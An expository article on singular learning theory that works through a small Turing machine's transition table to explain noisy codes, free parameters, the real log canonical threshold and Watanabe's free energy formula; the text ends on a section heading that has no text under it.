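# Effective and nominal parameters in singular models: redundant entries in a Turing machine's transition table

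## What are the parameters of a model that learns programs?

A parameter of a statistical model is a number to be estimated from data, such as the slope of a line fitted to a scatter of points. Textbook statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters. This works well for the line but badly for a large class of models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter values give exactly the same predictions. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with these models. It distinguishes the nominal parameter count d, which is the dimension of the parameter space, from an effective count that can be much smaller.

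The gap between the effective and nominal parameter counts is easiest to inspect when the model learns a small computer program, because each parameter belongs to one line of the program and a reader can work out by hand what it does. Daniel Murfet and co-workers built such a model in a series of papers. *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic* (Clift and Murfet, 2018) gives a way to run a program whose instructions are uncertain. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) turns this into a learning problem and reports the first experiments. *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics* (Waring, 2021), a master's thesis that Murfet supervised, develops the algebra. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, connects the geometry of the model to the errors a machine can make while it runs.

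### Turing machines and the detectA table

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. Its memory is a tape of squares, each holding one symbol, and a head sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. At every step it reads the symbol under the head and looks up the pair (state, symbol) in the transition table, which is its entire program. The entry for that pair gives the symbol to write on the square, the state to enter next, and the move to make (left, right or stay). According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out any effective calculation.

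The running example is a machine called detectA, whose job is to find out whether a string of A's and B's contains an A. It has three symbols (blank, A and B) and two states (reject and accept). It starts in state reject with its head on the first letter, and blanks surround the string. Waring gives this table:

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Next state | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject | blank | blank | reject | stay |
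| reject | A | A | accept | stay |
| reject | B | B | reject | right |
| accept | blank | blank | accept | stay |
| accept | A | A | accept | stay |
| accept | B | B | accept | stay |

On the string BAB, the machine reads B, stays in reject and moves right. It then reads A and enters accept, and no entry in the lower half of the table takes it out of that state. On BB, it moves right twice, reaches a blank and stays there in reject. The table has no instruction to halt, so an observer runs the machine for a fixed number of steps and then looks at the state. Clift and colleagues used ten steps in their experiments, which is enough for strings of up to ten letters, since the machine needs nine moves to reach an A in the tenth place and one more step to read it.

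Each entry offers 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations of components, so there are 18⁶ = 34,012,224 tables of this size (a direct count, not a figure from the papers). Murfet and Troiani print a second table that performs the same task, which Clift and colleagues found with their learning procedure. In this table, the head moves left after finding an A instead of staying put.

### From a table to a noisy code

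Suppose someone has a collection of strings, each with the correct verdict, and wants a transition table that reproduces the verdicts. Computer scientists call this program synthesis. As it stands, it is a search through a finite list of tables. A table can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, because the smallest possible change replaces a whole component, so there is no gradient to follow towards a better table.

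The remedy is to replace the definite values in each entry with probability distributions, one over the possible next states, one over the symbols to write, and one over the moves. Such a table is called a noisy code. The ordinary tables are the noisy codes in which every distribution puts all its weight on one value, and they form the corners of the continuous space of noisy codes.

Running a noisy code requires a second machine that takes the table as data, such as a universal Turing machine, which reads the description of another machine from a tape and imitates it step by step. The version that Clift and colleagues built has four tapes, which hold the description, the string, the imitated machine's current state, and scratch work. It scans the description line by line and compares the state and symbol at the start of each line with the current ones. When both match, it copies the line's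 remaining three components to the scratch tape, then carries them out at the end of the scan. Imitating one step takes ten steps per line plus five more, or 65 steps for the six lines of detectA. The machine is "pseudo-universal" because it can imitate only machines whose symbols and states are in its own alphabet. Murfet and Troiani point out that a larger alphabet accommodates any finite set of machines, which is all the learning problem requires.

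Noise enters only when the universal machine reads one of the three components of a line. Each time it reads a component, it draws a fresh sample from that component's distribution. The input string and the labels that identify each line's state and symbol are certain.

Drawing afresh each time the machine consults an entry changes the probability of a correct output. A short calculation shows this; it is not in the papers but can be checked against the table. It alters one component of detectA, so that in the entry for state reject and symbol B, the next state is reject with probability 1 − h and accept with probability h. The machine runs on BB for two steps, and the correct output is reject. It consults the altered component at each B, and drawing accept either time makes the output wrong because the machine cannot return to reject. The probability of a correct output is therefore (1 −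 h)². It would be 1 − h if the machine drew one complete table at the start and kept to it. For small h the probability of error is about 2h, and the factor of 2 matches Murfet and Troiani's catalogue of single read errors, in which exactly two errors in this component spoil the output on BB.

The model assumes more independence than this example needs. If a later step uses the current state in two places, the model computes the state separately for each, with new draws all the way back to the description tape. Ordinary probability would account for both uses referring to the same state. Clift and Murfet describe their rule as the reasoning of a "naive Bayesian" observer, who treats related quantities as independent. With this rule, the time needed for each step of a gradient-based search grows only polynomially with the length of the code, whereas with ordinary probability it grows exponentially.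 The rule also makes the formula for the output reflect how often the machine uses each component. A component used more often appears to a higher power, as h did above, and gradient descent adjusts it sooner.

### The nominal parameter count

The parameters of the model are the probabilities in the noisy code. A distribution over N symbols takes N − 1 numbers to specify, because the last probability is whatever remains when the others are subtracted from one. Likewise a distribution over M states takes M − 1 numbers, and one over three moves takes two. One entry therefore needs

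(N − 1) + (M − 1) + 2 = N + M

numbers. There is one entry for each pair of state and symbol, NM in all, so the dimension of the space of noisy codes is

d = NM(N + M).

Besides detectA, Clift and colleagues studied a larger problem called parityCheck, in which the machine must accept a string if it has as many A's as B's. A machine can do this by replacing one A and one B at a time with a fourth symbol, X, and returning to the start of the string after each pair. This takes six states: two for the verdicts, three for searching (for either letter, for an A, and for a B), and one for returning to the start.

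| Problem | Symbols (N) | States (M) | Entries (NM) | Numbers per entry (N + M) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| detectA | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| parityCheck | 4 | 6 | 24 | 10 | 240 |

The formula depends only on the size of the table. Adding a third state that detectA never enters raises d from 30 to 3 × 3 × 6 = 54, although the task and the way the machine solves it do not change.

### Likelihood, loss and belief

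A noisy code w assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to each output y given an input x, so ordinary statistics applies. The likelihood of w is the product, over all the examples, of the probabilities it assigns to the observed outputs.

Likelihood depends on which examples happened to turn up. The corresponding quantity without that element of luck is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the model with the true distribution q:

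K(w) = Σₓ q(x) Σᵧ q(y|x) log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x, w) ].

K(w) is how much lower, on average, the log-probability of an output is under w than under the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when w predicts perfectly on every input that can occur. The codes with K(w) = 0 are the solutions of the learning problem.

The definition causes trouble at the corners, where a code can give probability zero to something that happens and so have an infinite loss. Waring avoids this with output noise, as do Murfet and Troiani, adding a small fixed chance of a wrong label to both the truth and the model. The noise leaves the solutions where they were but changes the shape of the loss near them, so that K(w) behaves, up to constant factors, like the average squared probability of a wrong output. In the example with BB, that probability is about 2h, so the loss grows in proportion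 to h². Without output noise the loss would be −2 log(1 − h), which is about 2h for small h and so grows in proportion to h.

Bayesian learning adds a prior, a distribution over noisy codes that expresses what one believes before seeing the data. Clift and colleagues use the uniform prior, which favours no code over any other. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The result is the posterior, which expresses what one believes afterwards.

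Another separate calculation, which ignores output noise, gives the posterior for the one-component example. Let h have a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and let the data be m copies of BB, each with the verdict reject. The likelihood is (1 − h)²ᵐ, the posterior density is (2m + 1)(1 − h)²ᵐ, and the posterior mean of h is 1/(2m + 2). After ten examples, the mean is 1/22, or about 0.045. If the machine drew the component only once per run, the mean would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so ten examples constrain h more tightly when the machine draws the component twice.

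Any single code has zero posterior probability, even if it predicts perfectly, just as any exact real number has zero probability under a normal distribution. Only regions of codes can have positive probability, so the posterior probability around a solution grows with the volume of nearby codes that predict almost as well.

### Regular and singular models

In a regular model, the loss has the same kind of shape near every solution. Regularity requires that different parameters always give different predictions and that the Fisher information matrix be invertible everywhere. At a solution, this matrix consists of the second derivatives of K, which measure how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction. Because the matrix is invertible, the loss near the solution grows roughly with the square of the distance in every direction. A coin with unknown bias θ, strictly between 0 and 1, is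 a regular model. Each bias gives a different frequency of heads, and the curvature of the loss at the true bias is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is never zero.

A model that breaks either requirement is singular, and noisy codes generally break both. Waring observes that consistently renaming a machine's working states throughout the table changes the code without changing the behaviour. parityCheck has three states that are neither a verdict nor the starting state, so at least 3! = 6 corners of the space encode the same program. The Fisher matrix is degenerate because some components of a table have no effect on any output, so the loss has no curvature in those directions.

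Regular models have a well-known price per parameter, and the argument for it is short. To judge a model as a whole, a Bayesian averages the likelihood over the prior. With n examples the integrand near the best parameter looks roughly like exp(−nK(w)), and because K rises like a square in every direction, this is a bell-shaped bump whose width in each direction is proportional to 1/√n. A hundred times as much data makes the bump ten times narrower. In d dimensions its volume is proportional to n^(−d/2). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

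(loss of the best parameter on the data) + (d/2) log n,

apart from terms that do not grow with n. This is the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978, and a statistician who uses it chooses the model with the smallest value. Each parameter costs ½ log n, whatever it does.

The factor ½ appears when the loss grows with the square of h, as it does with output noise. In the noise-free calculation with BB, the loss grows in proportion to h. The averaged likelihood is then exactly 1/(2m + 1), and its negative logarithm grows like log m, twice the standard ½ log m for one parameter. This difference matters when comparing results across the papers, because Clift and colleagues define their loss without output noise.

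If noisy codes were regular, the penalty would be 15 log n for detectA and 120 log n for parityCheck. Each of Clift and colleagues' detectA data sets has 200 examples, so the detectA penalty would be 15 log 200, or about 79. But the bump argument holds only if the loss curves in all thirty directions. Where the loss is flat, more data does not narrow the bump, and the volume shrinks more slowly than n^(−15). Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 in the criterion with a number λ, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which measures how fast the volume of nearly perfect parameters shrinks. With output noise, λ cannot exceed d/2, so it is at most 15 for detectA.

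## Which parts of a transition table have no effect on behaviour?

The loss is flat in every direction that leaves the outputs unchanged. In a transition table, a reader can find these directions by running the machine by hand and checking what each component contributes. Parameters are free if they can all vary at once without changing any output, as long as the needed parameters keep their values. They must be tested together because two changes that are harmless separately can produce a wrong output in combination.

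### Entries and components that do nothing

The simplest case is an entry that the machine never uses. When detectA finds an A, it enters accept and stays on that square, so it reads an A at every later step. The entries for (accept, blank) and (accept, B) are therefore never used, and they could contain anything, even an instruction to go back to reject, without changing any verdict. Each entry has five parameters, so ten of the table's thirty parameters are free for this reason alone.

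Larger machines tend to have more of these entries. Waring uses a "Shift Machine", which moves a string of A's and B's to the left by the number of squares given by a digit in front of it. In one of its states, the head moves right through the string, where there are no digits to read. The table still needs an entry for that state and each digit, and Waring fills these entries with an instruction to halt.

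A whole state or symbol can also go unused. Clift and colleagues point out that if a machine uses only N′ of the N symbols and M′ of the M states, it never reads the other NM − N′M′ entries. The third state that detectA never enters has three such entries with six parameters each, which make up 18 of the 24 parameters that the state adds to d. The other six are the probabilities of entering the third state, one in each old entry. These are not free in the entries that the machine reads, because if the machine entered the third state, it would follow an entry that could contain anything.

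An entry can also be in constant use while one of its components has no effect. detectA uses the entry for (reject, A) on every string that contains an A, and the next state in that entry decides the verdict, but the move is irrelevant as long as all the entries for accept lead back to accept. The machine stays put in one of the two tables that Murfet and Troiani print and moves left in the other, and both work. The symbol written over the A is irrelevant for the same reason. The two tables have the same next state in all six entries but differ in ten of the twelve remaining components.

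Other components matter only for inputs that never occur. Waring considers a version of detectA in which every string has just one letter. The machine has no more letters to check after the first, so its move on reading a B doesn't matter, and two more parameters are free. In the original problem, a machine that did not move on reading a B would never find the A in BA.

The time limit also affects which entries change behaviour. Suppose we alter the entry for (reject, blank) so that the machine writes an A and stays put. On the string B, the machine reads the B at the first step and replaces a blank with an A at the second. At the third step it reads this A and wrongly accepts. With the two-step limit in Murfet and Troiani's worked example, the observer sees only correct verdicts on strings of one or two letters, but with a limit of ten steps the same alteration is an error.

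### Renamed states

Renaming working states gives parityCheck its six equivalent corners. Waring shows that the loss around each renamed corner is an exact copy of the loss around the original, so renaming does not make any parameter free.

Two such corners need not be connected by a path that preserves behaviour. Suppose swapping the state that searches for an A with the state that searches for a B turns one table into the other. Halfway along the straight line between them, each component on which the tables disagree takes either table's value with probability 1/2. After crossing off an A, the machine may then cross off either an A or a B as its partner. On the string AA, it therefore has some chance of pairing the two A's and wrongly accepting. The six renamings of parityCheck give six separate solutions, each with the same number of free directions as before.

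A short calculation, which is not in the papers, shows that the two kinds of redundancy also affect the posterior differently. Six identical copies multiply the volume of good codes by six, which lowers the Bayesian penalty by log 6, or about 1.8, however much data there is. A free parameter avoids the ½ log n that an ordinary parameter adds to the penalty. That is about 2.3 for the 100 examples in each of Clift and colleagues' parityCheck data sets and 6.9 for a million examples, and it keeps growing with n. detectA has no states to rename, since both of its states are verdicts.

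### Counting the tables that work

We start with ordinary transition tables, which contain no probabilities. In the simplest version of detectA, the input is one letter and the machine runs for one step. The machine uses either the (reject, A) entry or the (reject, B) entry, and the observer then looks at its state. The next state must be accept in the first entry and reject in the second. The other sixteen of the table's eighteen components have no effect, so they can take any value.

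Each of the two components that matter has two possible values, so exactly a quarter of all tables are solutions:

18⁶ / 4 = 34,012,224 / 4 = 8,503,056.

This is a direct count that readers can check without running anything. By the same reasoning, 28 of the 30 parameters are free in the space of noisy codes.

Counting tables and counting dimensions can give different results. A component that can take any of three values triples the number of tables and adds two dimensions, whereas renaming multiplies the number of tables and adds no dimensions. Also, even when two tables are both correct, the noisy codes between them may not be, because a noisy code draws each component separately.

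For example, the original table's entry for (reject, blank) has the machine write a blank and stay put. Another correct table has it write an A and move right, since the head then keeps moving right and never returns to that A. But if the written symbol is blank or A with equal probability, and the move is independently stay or right with equal probability, then a quarter of the time the machine writes an A and stays on it. At the next step it accepts a string that has no A. Free dimensions therefore have to be checked on the noisy codes themselves.

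### The free dimensions of detectA

Waring makes this count for the full problem by leaving a gap in the table wherever the value does not matter. Here "any" marks the gaps, and the last column gives the number of free parameters in each entry.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Next state | Move | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject | blank | blank | reject | any | 2 |
| reject | A | any | accept | any | 4 |
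| reject | B | B | reject | right | 0 |
| accept | blank | any | accept | any | 4 |
| accept | A | any | accept | any | 4 |
| accept | B | any | accept | any | 4 |

A free written symbol and a free move each contribute two dimensions, so 2 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 18 of the 30 dimensions are free.

All three accept entries lead back to accept, so the machine cannot leave that state once it has entered it. The symbols and moves in those entries are therefore irrelevant, as are the symbol and move in the entry for (reject, A), which takes the machine to accept. The machine reads a blank in state reject only after it has passed the whole string without finding an A. The move in that entry is free because the head then meets only B's and blanks, whichever way it goes. In the entry for (reject, B), the machine has to stay in reject and move right to continue the search.

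This table fixes the next state in (accept, blank) and (accept, B), although the original machine never reads those entries, because fixing them allows more parameters elsewhere to be free. If the machine must write an A and stay put after finding one, both entries are completely free, which gives ten free parameters, and the move on a blank brings the total to 12. If the head may instead move in any direction and write any symbol after finding an A, the machine can reach both entries, so their next states have to be accept. This removes two free parameters, but it frees the symbol and the move in (reject, A) and (accept, A), which adds eight, for a total of 12 − 2 + 8 = 18. Which parameters are free therefore depends on which ones are held fixed, and there is more than one way to choose them.

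Clift and colleagues had earlier found 14 free dimensions. They started from a noisy code that solves the problem and varied only the distributions that were already spread over more than one value, so they did not count components that had a definite value in that code but could have varied. The figures 14 and 18 are compatible because each is the dimension of a different family of solutions. Half the number of remaining parameters is an upper bound on the RLCT, so the larger family gives a tighter bound, 6 instead of 8.

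### Are there more than 18?

Waring's family leaves out at least one known solution. In the second table that Murfet and Troiani print, the machine in state reject writes a B when it reads a blank, and a blank when it reads a B. In Waring's table, it must leave both symbols unchanged. This suggests letting each of these two entries write either a blank or a B, in any proportion, which would add one dimension per entry, for a total of 20. The papers do not report this count.

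A lemma of Waring's shortens the check. The probability of a wrong verdict is a sum of products of the probabilities in the table. None of these products is negative, so the sum is zero only if every product contains a zero. Whether a noisy code is a solution therefore depends only on which of its probabilities are zero. It is enough to check whether any possible sequence of draws ends in a wrong verdict.

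If the string contains an A, the machine reads only B's before it reaches the first A. At each B it writes a blank or a B, stays in reject and moves right. This changes only squares behind it, so it reaches the first A at the same step as the original machine and enters accept. Every table entry for accept keeps the machine in accept, so the final verdict is correct.

Now take a string of B's. The machine starts in reject, with only B's and blanks on the tape. The entries for (reject, blank) and (reject, B) can write only those two symbols, so no A can appear. Both entries lead back to reject, so the machine is still in reject when the time runs out.

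The universal machine may sample the symbol under the head again each time it compares that symbol with a line of the table, so it may find two matching lines or none. The simulated machine's state is still certain at every step in both cases above, because any matching line contains the right next state, and when no line matches, the construction of Clift and colleagues leaves the state unchanged. The earlier conclusion therefore still holds, and detectA has at least 20 free dimensions. The upper bound on the RLCT falls from 6 to 5.

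If the move on a blank is free, the two entries cannot also be allowed to write an A. On the string B, the machine could write an A over the B, move right onto a blank, move left again and accept the A it had written. If the machine instead always moves right on a blank, it never returns to a square that it has visited in state reject, so it can write any of the three symbols in both entries. Fixing the move removes two dimensions and the two extra choices of symbol restore them, so this family also has 20 dimensions. The second printed table belongs to both 20-dimensional families. The solutions of detectA therefore include at least two flat pieces that meet, and this check does not rule out a larger piece.

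The extra choices also increase the number of ordinary tables. Waring's table has nine gaps with three possible values each, giving 3⁹ = 19,683 solutions, or one table in 1,728. Allowing either of two symbols in each of two entries multiplies this by four, to 78,732, or one table in 432. These are again direct counts, and the true number of solutions is higher because other families exist.

### Rare inputs and impossible inputs

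The one-letter version of detectA has more free parameters than the full problem because longer strings never occur in it. Waring proves that when the number of possible inputs is finite, the RLCT depends on which inputs have positive probability and not on how large those probabilities are. In that case, making longer strings rare does not change the RLCT, as long as each keeps a positive probability.

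The proof is brief. The loss is a weighted sum

K(w) = Σₓ q(x) Kₓ(w),

where Kₓ(w) is the loss on input x alone, which is never negative. Let K′ be the loss with other frequencies q′(x), positive for the same inputs. If c₁ is the smallest of the ratios q(x)/q′(x) and c₂ is the largest, then

c₁K′(w) ≤ K(w) ≤ c₂K′(w)

for every code w. Both constants are positive and finite because there are only finitely many ratios. The two losses are zero at the same codes, and near those codes they differ by no more than a constant factor. A constant factor changes the volume of nearly perfect codes but not the rate at which that volume shrinks as the tolerated loss goes to zero.

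The data for detectA show how large the factor can be. In one of Clift and colleagues' settings, a string's length is drawn uniformly from 4 to 10, and its letters are then drawn uniformly too. A given four-letter string has probability 1/7 × 1/16 = 1/112, and a given ten-letter string has probability 1/7 × 1/1,024 = 1/7,168. If all 2,032 strings were equally likely, each would have probability 1/2,032. The ratio of the original probability to this one runs from about 0.28 to about 18, so switching to equal probabilities could change the loss considerably, but the RLCT would stay the same.

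With infinitely many inputs, the argument fails because the ratios may come arbitrarily close to zero or grow without limit. Waring proves only a lower bound for that case, using a suitable finite subset of the inputs. In the problems considered here, a single time limit for all inputs removes the difficulty. In ten steps, for example, the head cannot read beyond the tenth letter, so all strings with the same first ten letters lead to the same calculation, and only finitely many cases are distinct.

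Adding a new input to the list is a bigger change than altering the frequencies. It can eliminate solutions but not create them, and Waring shows that, starting from a finite list, it never lowers the RLCT. To study the transition between the two versions of detectA, he mixes them. A fraction 1 − α of the examples are single letters, and the remaining α come from strings of all lengths up to some maximum. The result on frequencies implies that every positive α gives the same RLCT. The value can drop only at α = 0, where the longer strings disappear.

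In a small data set, a table entry that affects behaviour can appear to have no effect. For example, a machine that stays put when it reads a B gives a wrong verdict only on strings that begin with B and contain an A later on. If the maximum length is nine, a direct calculation gives these strings a total probability of about 0.39α. For α = 0.01, that is roughly one example in 257, and a data set of 200 examples has a 46% chance of containing none of them. The machine would then fit the data perfectly, and its move on a B would look like a free parameter.

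## What is the RLCT, and why does it measure effective dimension?

We can find a shape's dimension from how fast its volume shrinks as we scale it down. Halving the sides of a square reduces its area to a quarter, and halving the sides of a cube reduces its volume to an eighth. The real log canonical threshold (RLCT) applies this idea to the set of nearly perfect parameters, so it gives a sensible measure of dimension even where counting coordinates does not.

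### Dimension as a rate of shrinking

For a tolerance t, let V(t) be the probability that a parameter drawn from the prior has a loss K(w) below t. With a uniform prior, this is the share of the parameter space that is nearly perfect. As t goes to zero,

V(t) ≈ C t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1),

where C is a constant. The exponent λ is the RLCT. The whole number m, which is at least 1, is its multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out, and otherwise it is a slow correction to the power of t. Comparing the volumes at two tolerances isolates the exponent. For any fixed a between 0 and 1,

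λ = lim log[V(at)/V(t)] / log a as t → 0.

Suppose the loss near a solution is a sum of d′ squares, K = w₁² + … + w_d′², and the remaining d − d′ parameters do not affect it. Then K is below t exactly when the first d′ coordinates lie in a ball of radius √t. The volume of that ball is proportional to (√t)^d′ = t^(d′/2), so λ = d′/2.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives the example of ten variables and a loss that is a sum of eight squares. The points with loss below t form a ball in those eight variables. Reducing t by a factor of 100 makes the ball's radius 10 times smaller and its volume 10⁸ times smaller, so the volume scales as t^λ with λ = log(10⁻⁸)/log(10⁻²) = 4. The two free variables don't change this exponent. Doubling λ gives eight, the number of variables that affect the loss, which is why 2λ serves as the effective parameter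 count.

For a sum of squares, it is easier to use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of K. Its rank is the number of directions in which the loss curves, which here is d′. The introductory article *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains that this method fails in general because the Hessian can vanish at a solution where the loss is not flat. For example, the second derivative of K = w⁴ is zero at w = 0, so judging by the rank, the model has no effective parameters, yet changing w does change the predictions. The volume gives a better answer, because the loss is below t when w is within t^(1/4) of zero, so λ = 1/4 and w counts as half a parameter.

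### The RLCT as a pole

Measuring V(t) directly is impractical when K depends on thirty variables in a complicated way. Clift and colleagues, like Murfet and Troiani, therefore define the RLCT through the zeta function of the learning problem,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the density of the prior. When z is positive, the integral is finite. When z is negative, K(w)^z becomes infinite at the solutions, and the integral converges only if there is little enough volume near them.

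For example, if K = w² and w is uniform between 0 and 1, the integral equals 1/(2z + 1). This is defined for every z except −1/2, where it has a pole. In general, ζ extends in the same way to the whole complex plane apart from poles at negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m.

This agrees with the definition by volume. Grouping the parameters by their loss turns the integral into ∫ t^z dV(t). If V(t) = t^λ for t between 0 and 1, the integral equals λ/(z + λ), which has its pole at −λ.

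The general proof uses resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. It says that near any solution there are new coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which K is a product of powers,

K = (positive function) × u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

and in which the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume is also a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d), times a function that is never zero. Several overlapping sets of coordinates may be necessary to cover the neighbourhood. In each set, the zeta function breaks up into one-variable integrals, and the coordinate uᵢ produces a pole at −(hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ). The RLCT is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ) over all the coordinates.

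For example, the loss K = x² + y² is not a product of powers, but substituting x = u and y = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²), where 1 + v² is never zero. The substitution stretches area by a factor of |u|. The exponents for u are therefore 2k = 2 and h = 1, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as expected for two squares. These coordinates cover the region where |y| is at most |x|, and swapping x and y covers the rest.

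The theorem guarantees that λ exists and is a positive rational number, and there is an algorithm for finding the coordinates. But the work grows quickly, and Waring needs three successive substitutions even for the two-variable function x³ + y on a square. Exact values are known mainly for particular families of models. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, derive exact formulas for factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones.

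### Rules for calculating the RLCT

Small Turing machines rarely require a full resolution, because a few rules are enough.

If the loss is a sum of two parts that depend on separate groups of parameters, the RLCTs of the parts add. A single term w^(2k) is below t when w is within t^(1/(2k)) of zero, so it contributes 1/(2k) to the RLCT. A square contributes 1/2, a fourth power 1/4 and a sixth power 1/6. The multiplicities combine to m₁ + m₂ − 1, and each of these terms has multiplicity 1, so their sum does too.

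If the loss is instead a product of two such parts, it is small whenever either part is small. The RLCT of the product is the smaller of the two, and in a tie the multiplicities add. For K = a²b², both factors have RLCT 1/2, so the product has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A direct calculation confirms this when a and b are uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is below t when ab is below s = √t, and the area of that region is

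s + ∫ₛ¹ (s/a) da = s(1 + log 1/s) = √t (1 + ½ log 1/t).

The table compares four losses on the same unit square. Its last column gives the share of parameters with a loss below one millionth.

| Loss | V(t) for small t | λ | m | Share at t = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | πt/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.00000079 |
| a² (b is free) | √t | 1/2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| a²b² | √t (1 + ½ log 1/t) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.0079 |
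| a⁴ (b is free) | t^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.032 |

The losses a² and a²b² have the same RLCT, but at this tolerance the second has about eight times as many nearly perfect parameters, entirely because its multiplicity is higher.

Solutions to the same problem can have different local RLCTs. The RLCT of the whole problem is the smallest of these, because the volume with the smallest exponent shrinks most slowly.

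A prior whose density is positive and smooth near the solutions affects the constant C but not λ. A density that vanishes at a solution changes λ. For example, if the density is proportional to w near w = 0, then h = 1 in the formula above, and w² contributes (1 + 1)/2 = 1 instead of 1/2. This matters for noisy codes because some priors on probabilities, though not the uniform prior, vanish at the corners, where the ordinary transition tables lie.

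The last rule gives an upper bound when an exact value is out of reach. Suppose the solutions include a smooth family of dimension d − c, so that c parameters must keep particular values. The number c is the codimension of the family. Watanabe proved in his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, that

λ ≤ c/2.

K is zero on the family and never negative, so it has a minimum there and its first derivatives vanish. At a small distance r from the family, K is then at most a constant times r². Every parameter within a distance proportional to √t is therefore nearly perfect, and the volume of that region is proportional to t^(c/2). The total volume of nearly perfect parameters may be larger, because K may be flatter in some directions or there may be other solutions nearby.

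This rule gives the bounds of 8, 6 and 5 for detectA, from 14, 18 and 20 free dimensions respectively. An isolated solution has c = d, so λ never exceeds d/2.

The rules give the exact RLCT for the one-step version of detectA, which has 28 free parameters. Let a be the probability of entering reject on reading an A, and b the probability of entering accept on reading a B. With output noise, the loss behaves like a² + b², so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

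### The free energy formula

The free energy Fₙ is the negative logarithm of the likelihood of n examples, averaged over the prior. It is the quantity that the Bayesian information criterion approximates for regular models. Watanabe's formula, as he gives it in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), is

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + (a random term that does not grow with n).

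Here Lₙ(w₀) is the average loss of the best parameter w₀ on the data. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier criterion.

The exponent of the volume becomes the coefficient of log n in a short calculation. If the loss on the data equalled its average exactly, the likelihood of w relative to a perfect parameter would be exp(−nK(w)). Averaging this over the prior and grouping the parameters by loss gives

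∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = n ∫ e^(−nt) V(t) dt.

Because of the factor e^(−nt), the integral depends mainly on losses up to about 1/n, where V(t) ≈ Ct^λ if m = 1. The integral is then approximately CΓ(λ + 1)n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, and its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. The full proof also has to control the random difference between the loss on the data and its average.

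Watanabe's theorem requires four conditions, according to *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019). In outline, the parameter space must be closed and bounded, the loss must be analytic (locally equal to a power series), and the prior must be well behaved near the best parameters. The fourth limits how much the log-likelihood ratio between a parameter and the best one can fluctuate relative to its average. Murfet and Troiani satisfy these conditions by assuming that some code predicts perfectly and by adding output noise.

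For the one-step machine with 1,000 examples, the penalty λ log n is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A regular model of the same nominal size, 30 parameters, would have a penalty of 15 log 1,000, or about 103.6 nats. The difference of almost 97 nats comes from the 28 extra parameters that a regular model would have to determine from the data.

As Watanabe stresses, the RLCT depends on the unknown true distribution as well as on the model. This is why it can differ between the one-letter and full versions of detectA.

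The formula also applies to a small neighbourhood of one solution, with the local RLCT in place of the global one. Two programs that solve the problem perfectly have identical losses on every data set, so the comparison depends on the remaining terms. If their local RLCTs are 3 and 5, the posterior odds in favour of the first grow in proportion to n². An imperfect program can still have lower free energy than a perfect one when n is small enough. For example, if the imperfect program has an average loss 0.01 nats above the best possible and a local RLCT of 1, and the perfect program has a local RLCT of 3, this happens as long as 0.01n is less than 2 log n, which holds up to about 1,460 examples.

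These comparisons ignore the smaller terms, which can matter at realistic sample sizes. At n = 1,000, the penalty for K = a² is ½ log n, or about 3.45 nats, ignoring constant terms. For K = a²b², the higher multiplicity subtracts log log n, or about 1.93 nats, which leaves about 1.52. Murfet and Troiani expect such terms to play a significant role in program synthesis and treat the RLCT as a starting point.

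### Prediction error

The RLCT also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new examples. Such a learner does not choose one parameter. It averages the predictions of all of them, weighted by the posterior. The Bayes generalisation error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to this averaged prediction, and its expected value is approximately

λ/n.

This follows from the free energy by way of an exact identity. The probability that the learner assigns to the next output is the averaged likelihood of n + 1 examples divided by that of n. The negative logarithm of this probability is Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ. Subtracting the loss of a perfect parameter and averaging over data sets leaves the expected generalisation error. Since the penalty is λ log n, the difference is about

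λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n.

The last step is only a heuristic, because the terms left out of the free energy formula could in principle change by a comparable amount from n to n + 1. Watanabe proves the result separately for the case where the model contains the truth and the learner uses the ordinary posterior. The result does not describe a single parameter that gradient descent finds.

With 1,000 examples, the expected error is about 0.001 nats for the one-step machine and 0.015 for a regular model with 30 parameters. The penalty in the free energy is the sum of these errors over sample sizes from 1 to n, since λ/1 + λ/2 + … + λ/n is approximately λ log n.

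The free energy and the generalisation loss can favour different models because complexity weighs more heavily in the free energy. In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022), Watanabe compares the penalty of λ log n in the free energy with the corresponding λ in the generalisation loss multiplied by n.

### At the edge of the parameter space

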